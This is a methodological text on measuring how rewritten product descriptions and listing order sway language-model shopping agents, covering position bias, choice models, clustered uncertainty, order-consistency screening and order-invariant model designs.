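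Fully randomising the order on a site with real customers reduces sales. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes a method that loses fewer sales, which Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, used with human visitors. Half the searches kept their normal order. In each of the others, Thumbtack swapped one randomly chosen pair of professionals, usually neighbours such as the third and fourth. It then compared the pair's average contact rate in third place with their average in fourth, so differences in quality between the professionals cancelled out.

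The programme reduced the share of visitors who contacted anyone by about 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The measured position effects were much smaller than Thumbtack's earlier estimates from unrandomised searches. Demsyn-Jones adds that visitors may stop trusting a list that looks random, so a full shuffle can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. An agent that notices an oddly sorted page might react the same way, and small swaps would reduce that risk too.

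### Untreated reruns and meaningless edits

Even with perfectly balanced positions, a measured gain can include changes unrelated to persuasion. The model may have changed between runs, or it may respond to any edit, persuasive or not.

An untreated rerun tests the old text a second time, in the same orders and over the same period as the new text. Any difference between the two sets of old-text runs comes from chance or from changes over time. Mixing the runs of all versions together spreads changes over time evenly across them, and Li and colleagues shuffled their trials in this way. A rerun also shows how often a significance test gives a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, the 24 comparisons in the ACES seller experiment would produce about one significant result even if no rewrite had any effect.

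A meaningless edit changes the wording without giving the buyer a reason to choose differently. For example, the model that writes the persuasive description could also write a plain paraphrase of similar length. If the persuasive version gains 10 points and the paraphrase gains 8, most of the gain comes from rewriting the listing at all. The seller still gets all 10 points, so the paraphrase helps explain the effect but doesn't reduce it.

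Researchers can't easily tell in advance which edits are meaningless. When Li and colleagues renamed a tool's field for an email's recipient from "to" to "receiver", models chose the edited tool over an otherwise identical one in 35–51% of runs. Naming the field "recipient_id" instead cut that to 1–10%, probably because the name suggests an identification number rather than an email address.

Layout can also affect which evidence a model favours. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models pairs of conflicting claims, with the supporting evidence in different formats and in random order. The models tended to favour evidence in ordinary prose or lists of linked facts over evidence in tables and fact boxes. When the format was the same, they favoured the version with more facts. Turning a lamp's description into a table, or padding it with trivial details, would therefore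 be a poor choice of neutral edit.

Using several paraphrases guards against picking one that happens to help or hurt. A test takes 800 runs if it has four conditions (the new text, the old text, an untreated rerun and a set of paraphrases) and runs each one in all eight rotations of 25 shuffled lists.

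## Analysing the results, and corrections that change what is measured

After a test, the researcher has a record of which lamp the model picked in each run, which text the treated lamp had, and where every lamp stood. With two lamps, four choice shares contain nearly all the information of interest. With eight, researchers usually fit a choice model, which can use all the runs together even though the lamps change position between them.

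### A choice model for several items

The conditional logit model from the ACES experiments can include the text of a listing. In run *i*, lamp *j* stands at position *k* and has the score

$$U_{ij} = \theta_j + \beta\,T_{ij} + \gamma_k + \delta_k\,T_{ij}$$

As before, a lamp's choice share is exp(*U*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all the lamps. In the score *U*, θ*j* is the lamp's own appeal with its original text, including the appeal of its brand, price and reviews. *T* is 1 if the lamp has the new text and 0 if it has the old. The position term γ*k* is the effect of position *k* relative to a reference position, such as last place, where γ and δ are both zero. The text term β is the effect of the new text in the reference position, and the interaction term δ*k* is how much larger or smaller that effect is in position *k*, so the new text adds β + δ*k* to the lamp's score. With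 two lamps, γ₁ − γ₂ is the *d* of the two-item model.

If a change adds *b* to an item's score, its choice share goes from *p* to

$$\frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}$$

With β = 0.5, the text would raise a lamp's share of choices in last place from 12.5% to 19.1%. If δ is 0.3 in first place, the text adds 0.8 there and would raise a 30% share to 48.8%. The size of a coefficient depends on its units. With GPT-4.1, Allouah and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 1.0 for the top row and 8.3 for ratings, but the 8.3 is for a whole star. A tenth of a star adds 0.83, which raises a product's share from 10% to 20.3%.

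Their model has no interaction between badges and positions, so each badge gets one effect for the whole page. Estimating the interaction takes a lot of data. With 200 runs per text and eight positions, each version appears about 25 times in each position, and the estimated effect at a single position has a standard error of about 0.8 in log-odds, more than the 0.5 in the example. Grouping the positions into top, middle and bottom is often more practical.

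When a model returns probabilities, researchers don't need to estimate a share from repeated picks. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) analyses the log-odds between a standard and a premium product directly, with a separate constant for each pair of options and a term for their order.

A text that wins every run has no finite β, because a larger value would always fit the data better. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem by raising the price of the product that carries the sales phrase until the model picks it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the phrase's price-equivalent. In six of their test conditions with GPT-4o, the product with the phrase won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Price-equivalents are harder to compare across models, because even a weak phrase will have a high price-equivalent if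 the model's choices depend little on price.

### Similar items and other assumptions

The choice model assumes that influences add up on the log-odds scale and that the language model behaves the same way throughout the test. It also assumes that the ratio between two items' shares doesn't depend on what else is in the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose a model picks a brass desk lamp and a floor lamp equally often, and a second, nearly identical brass desk lamp is then added to the list. The formula predicts that the model will now pick each lamp a third of the time. But a model that first decides between a desk lamp and a floor lamp would still pick the floor lamp half the time and split the rest between the two desk lamps. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*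 (2026) notes that people's choice ratios also shift when a list gains a similar option, or a decoy that is plainly worse than one of the others. The paper tests whether Jev's ratios shift too, and reports finding no earlier direct measurement for a model of that kind.

For susceptibility, the assumption determines which rivals lose share when the treated lamp gains it. If the treated lamp's share rises from 12.5% to 19.1%, the formula takes those 6.6 points from the seven rivals in proportion to their shares. But a description that stresses dimming might take nearly all of them from the only other dimmable lamp. An estimate of β from a list with one close rival could then be a poor guide to a shop with five close rivals. Researchers can test the assumption by removing a rival from a random half of the runs and seeing whether the ratio between the shares of two remaining lamps changes.

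The plain difference in choice share between the old and new texts, measured in balanced positions, doesn't require the independence assumption, so it is worth reporting beside β. However, it applies only to the rivals in the test.

### Why products count and repeated calls don't

Calling a model 200 times with the same eight lamps reveals a lot about how it treats those lamps but very little about how it treats other products, such as mousepads. The uncertainty in a claim about one listing comes from the order of the listings and the randomness in the model's output. If the claim is about listings in general, the uncertainty comes mostly from differences between products, and more calls with the same products don't reduce it.

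In the ACES seller experiment with GPT-4.1, the mousepad and the office lamp produced most of the average gain of 5.6 points. The other six products gained only about 1.2 points on average. The reported standard error is 1.3 points, but treating the eight products as a sample would give about 3.0, even if those six had all gained the same amount. The average gain would then not be statistically significant at the 5% level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewriting helped some of these products, but weak evidence about its average effect across products in general.

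Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(n - 1)$$

Here *n* is the number of calls per product and ρ is the correlation between calls for the same product. With 20 products, 200 calls each and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 11. The 4,000 calls carry about as much information as 365 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is too small by a factor of 3.3.

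Clustered standard errors correct for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes them as a sliding scale. If all the scores in a group move together, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error. Another method is the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws 20 products at random, with replacement, from the original 20, keeps all the runs of each one drawn, and recalculates the average gain. The middle 95% of a few thousand such averages is the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups this way.

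In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated several model judges evaluating the same pairs of answers. When the analysis treated every judgment as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 83–84% of the time. Grouping the judgments by prompt raised this to about 95%. But when the analysis left out position and the judges' other biases, the intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time in the smallest simulation, even with grouping. This fell to 36% in the largest because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

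These methods need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate raises false alarms 8–12% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six product pairs in each of two categories, and they warn that their intervals may be too narrow. For one strong sales phrase, the price-equivalent was 12.9% overall but ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers a Bayesian model that includes the groups. A researcher will usually learn more from testing 50 lamps 20 times each than from testing five lamps 200 times each.

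### Three ways to combine two orders

In the earlier example with *t* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the lamp with the new text won 81.8% of runs when listed first and 37.8% when listed second. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine these two figures into one.

The simplest way to combine the two shares is to average them, which gives 59.8%. A second way is to convert each share to log-odds (1.5 and −0.5), average those to get 0.5, and convert back, which gives 62.2%. The third way is to pair each run with a run in the reverse order and keep only the pairs in which the model picked the same lamp twice. If the runs are independent, the treated lamp wins both runs in 30.9% of pairs and the rival wins both in 11.4%. The researcher discards the other 58% of pairs, and the treated lamp wins 73% of those that remain.

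| Position effect | Average share | From averaged log-odds | Share of consistent pairs | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 47% |
| *d* = 1 | 59.8% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 58% |
| *d* = 3 | 52.3% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 90% |

The share of consistent pairs doesn't change with *d*, which makes it look like a clean measure. But it is too high even when there is no position effect. The odds that the treated lamp wins both runs, compared with the rival winning both, are

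$$e^{t+d} \times e^{t-d} = e^{2t}$$

so position cancels and the pull of the text doubles. A researcher who reports 73% as the model's preference has counted the text twice. Even without a position effect, chance makes 47% of the pairs inconsistent.

The three figures measure different things. A seller whose lamp will appear first in half of cases can expect 59.8% of sales. The lamp would win 62.2% if position had no influence, provided that *d* is the same for both texts. Its share is 73.1% of the purchases made by an assistant that asks the model in both orders and buys only when the answers agree.

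The average share also affects any analysis that uses it as input. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues calculated how much a judge's response to quality appears to shrink when an analysis averages the two orders and leaves out position. For answers of nearly equal quality, it is multiplied by 1 − *D*², where *D* is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. With *d* = 1, *D* is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79, which reduces a pull of 0.5 to about 0.39, or an average share of 59.7%. The shrinkage measured in 15 real judges followed this formula closely. On the MT-Bench questions, the analysis without position ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4, and adding position reversed that ranking, in line with human votes.

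Price-equivalents have the same problem. For the phrase "Only a few left in stock", GPT-4o accepted a price increase of 6.1% when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The midpoint is 3.5%, but pooling the choices from both orders before finding the 50% point gives 1.6%. Buecheler and colleagues describe the pooled figure as a summary for a balanced order and warn against treating it as a measure of the phrase's strength independent of position.

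### Order consistency as an entry test

Some models follow position so closely that it is unclear whether they have any preferences to measure. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) screened out such models before estimating anything. He gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotel rooms in New York, half with two options and half with three, and repeated each choice with the options swapped. He then fitted a logit model to the two-option choices, with terms for price, review score and other features, and a constant for the effect of being listed first.

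A model passes the test if it picks the first-listed of two hotels in 15–85% of cases. Five models failed because they picked the first hotel too often. Llama 3.2 1B picked it every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B nearly every time, and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models 88.2% of the time. The highest rate among the models that passed was 80.7%, so any upper limit from 81% to 88% would have excluded the same five.

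The test is useful because a model that almost always picks the first option gives results that are easy to misread. Its price coefficient is near zero, which would normally mean that it is indifferent to price, but it may not have compared the prices at all. Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't uncover hidden preferences in these models. Four of them still picked the first hotel about 90% of the time or more. Qwen3 0.6B fell to 52%, but the hotels' features explained very little of its choices, which shows that a model can pass the test on its first-place rate without having useful preferences.

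The rate can also mislead when opposite position effects cancel out. A model that always picks the first of two good hotels and the second of two poor ones could score 50% while never choosing the same hotel in both orders. *Fragile Preferences* found tendencies of this kind, so a useful second check is how often the model picks the same option in both orders.

The main objection to the test is that it removes the models most exposed to position. As Kireyev points out, whoever controls the listing order controls 88–100% of these five models' bookings. An average over the remaining 23 models would understate the importance of position, and anyone deploying one of the five would learn nothing from it about their model's main weakness.

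Failing the test also doesn't prove that a model has no preferences. Both 8-billion-parameter Llama models responded weakly to price in the two-option choices. When Kireyev gave one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, five hotels to choose from, it picked the first 61% of the time, but it also responded to price more strongly than Phi-4 Mini, which had passed the test. A lower price or better wording could therefore still help a seller with a model that the test had excluded.

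*Utility Engineering* (2025) treats order-following as information about preferences. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. On this reading, the model answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose, so averaging the two orders correctly scores the pair as a tie. This explanation fits a model that follows position only when the options are close, but not Llama 3.2 1B, which picked the first hotel however much the two differed.

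The test seems right for deciding which models' price or wording coefficients to interpret, but not for deciding which models to include in a study of influence. A researcher can publish every model's first-place rate, and should record the susceptibility of models that fail the test as unmeasured rather than zero.

### Corrections that create a different system

Developers can reduce a model's position bias instead of controlling for it in the measurement. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways to do this for decision models, the class that includes Jev. On a difficult exam, the ten models they tested lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy when an answer counted only if it was right in every order tested.

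Several kinds of method correct for order effects. Calibration estimates how much the model favours each position, often from a small sample of questions asked in several orders, and divides that preference out of later answers. Averaging asks the same question in several orders and combines the probabilities. Training on shuffled lists tries to teach the model to ignore order. Order-invariant attention changes which text the model can use as it processes each option. In one version, called tree attention, it can use the question and that option's own text but not the other options. All the options also get the same position numbers, so the model cannot tell which came first.

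Calibration and shuffled training had little effect in these tests. Averaging requires many calls, such as 151 to rotate a list of 151 options through every position. Tree attention needed only one call and removed order effects completely. It reduced accuracy by 1.1 points when the researchers added it to a finished model, but caused no average loss when they trained a model with it. *Set-LLM* (2025) and, for ranking recommendations, *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) also build order-invariance into the model.

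Both parts of such a design seem necessary. In *Ranked by Position*, reordering could push 12.0% of irrelevant films into the top five. Restricting attention between films lowered that share to 7.0%, giving all the films the same position numbers lowered it to 9.0%, and only doing both lowered it to zero. The design can reduce performance more than in the tests of decision models. For books, the order-invariant ranker's quality score fell from 0.618 to 0.510.

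These are good reasons to correct a deployed system. But a researcher who corrects a model to get a cleaner measurement ends up measuring a system that nobody is using. In this table, the two lamps are equal, the new text has *t* = 0.5, and the position effect is strong, at *d* = 3. The old text wins half the time in every row.

| How the system chooses | Share with the new text | Gain |
|---|---|---|
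| Unmodified model, each order half the time | 52.3% | 2.3 points |
| Position effect removed, choice sampled | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| Probabilities averaged over both orders, higher one wins | 100% | 50 points |

In the last system, the new text raises the lamp's average probability to 52.3%. Averaging has removed the influence of position, but it also means the system buys the lamp every time, even though the preference is slight, because the average is above 50%. Real lamps are rarely so evenly matched, and if one were clearly preferred, the same rewrite might change nothing. In either case, the 2.3-point effect measured on the unmodified model would poorly predict the effect on the corrected one, and vice versa.

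A correction for position can change how a text sways the model as well as how strongly. If a description persuades partly by making the rival description look plain, tree attention might weaken that effect, because the model processes each description separately. Calibration assumes that the position preference in its sample also holds for the new text, so it will correct too much or too little if the text changes that preference.

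Asking for choices one at a time also changes the task. Bito and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B pick a single film, removed it from the list and asked again until none remained. For thirty films, agreement between the rankings produced from a list and from its reverse rose from 0.47 to 0.69. With books, the same method made the top recommendations less accurate. An assistant that chooses this way needs its own susceptibility test, which runs both the old and new texts through the corrected system.

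### What a study should report

Readers first need to know which effect the study measured, so researchers need to state whether they or a search system set the positions, and print the old text, the new text and the rival listings in full. Buecheler and colleagues include the comparison text in the definition of what they measure, because testing a phrase against no phrase can give a different result from testing it against a neutral sentence.

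The report should also give the exact model version, the dates, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the full prompt. In *PriceBench*, Phi-4 Mini would pay about $1,020 for an extra point of review score when it answered with a single letter, and $147 when it reasoned first. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers publish profiles of how their shopping agents respond to position, price and badges, so that others could compare these profiles across versions.

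The study should state the number of products, orders and repeats separately, since a large total number of calls can come from only a few products. It should explain how it grouped the runs when calculating uncertainty, how many comparisons it made, and how it corrected for them. It should also report how many runs produced no answer and which models it left out. Buecheler and colleagues dropped Nova Pro because it failed to answer 21% of the time, and readers would want to know about that failure rate before using the model to shop.

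The most useful results table gives each text's choice share in each position, along with how often choices changed between identical runs. The average gain can follow, in percentage points and in log-odds, with the rule for combining orders. In a test with two items, a reader can use the table's four shares to calculate the average share, the effect with position removed and, if the runs were independent, the share of consistent pairs.
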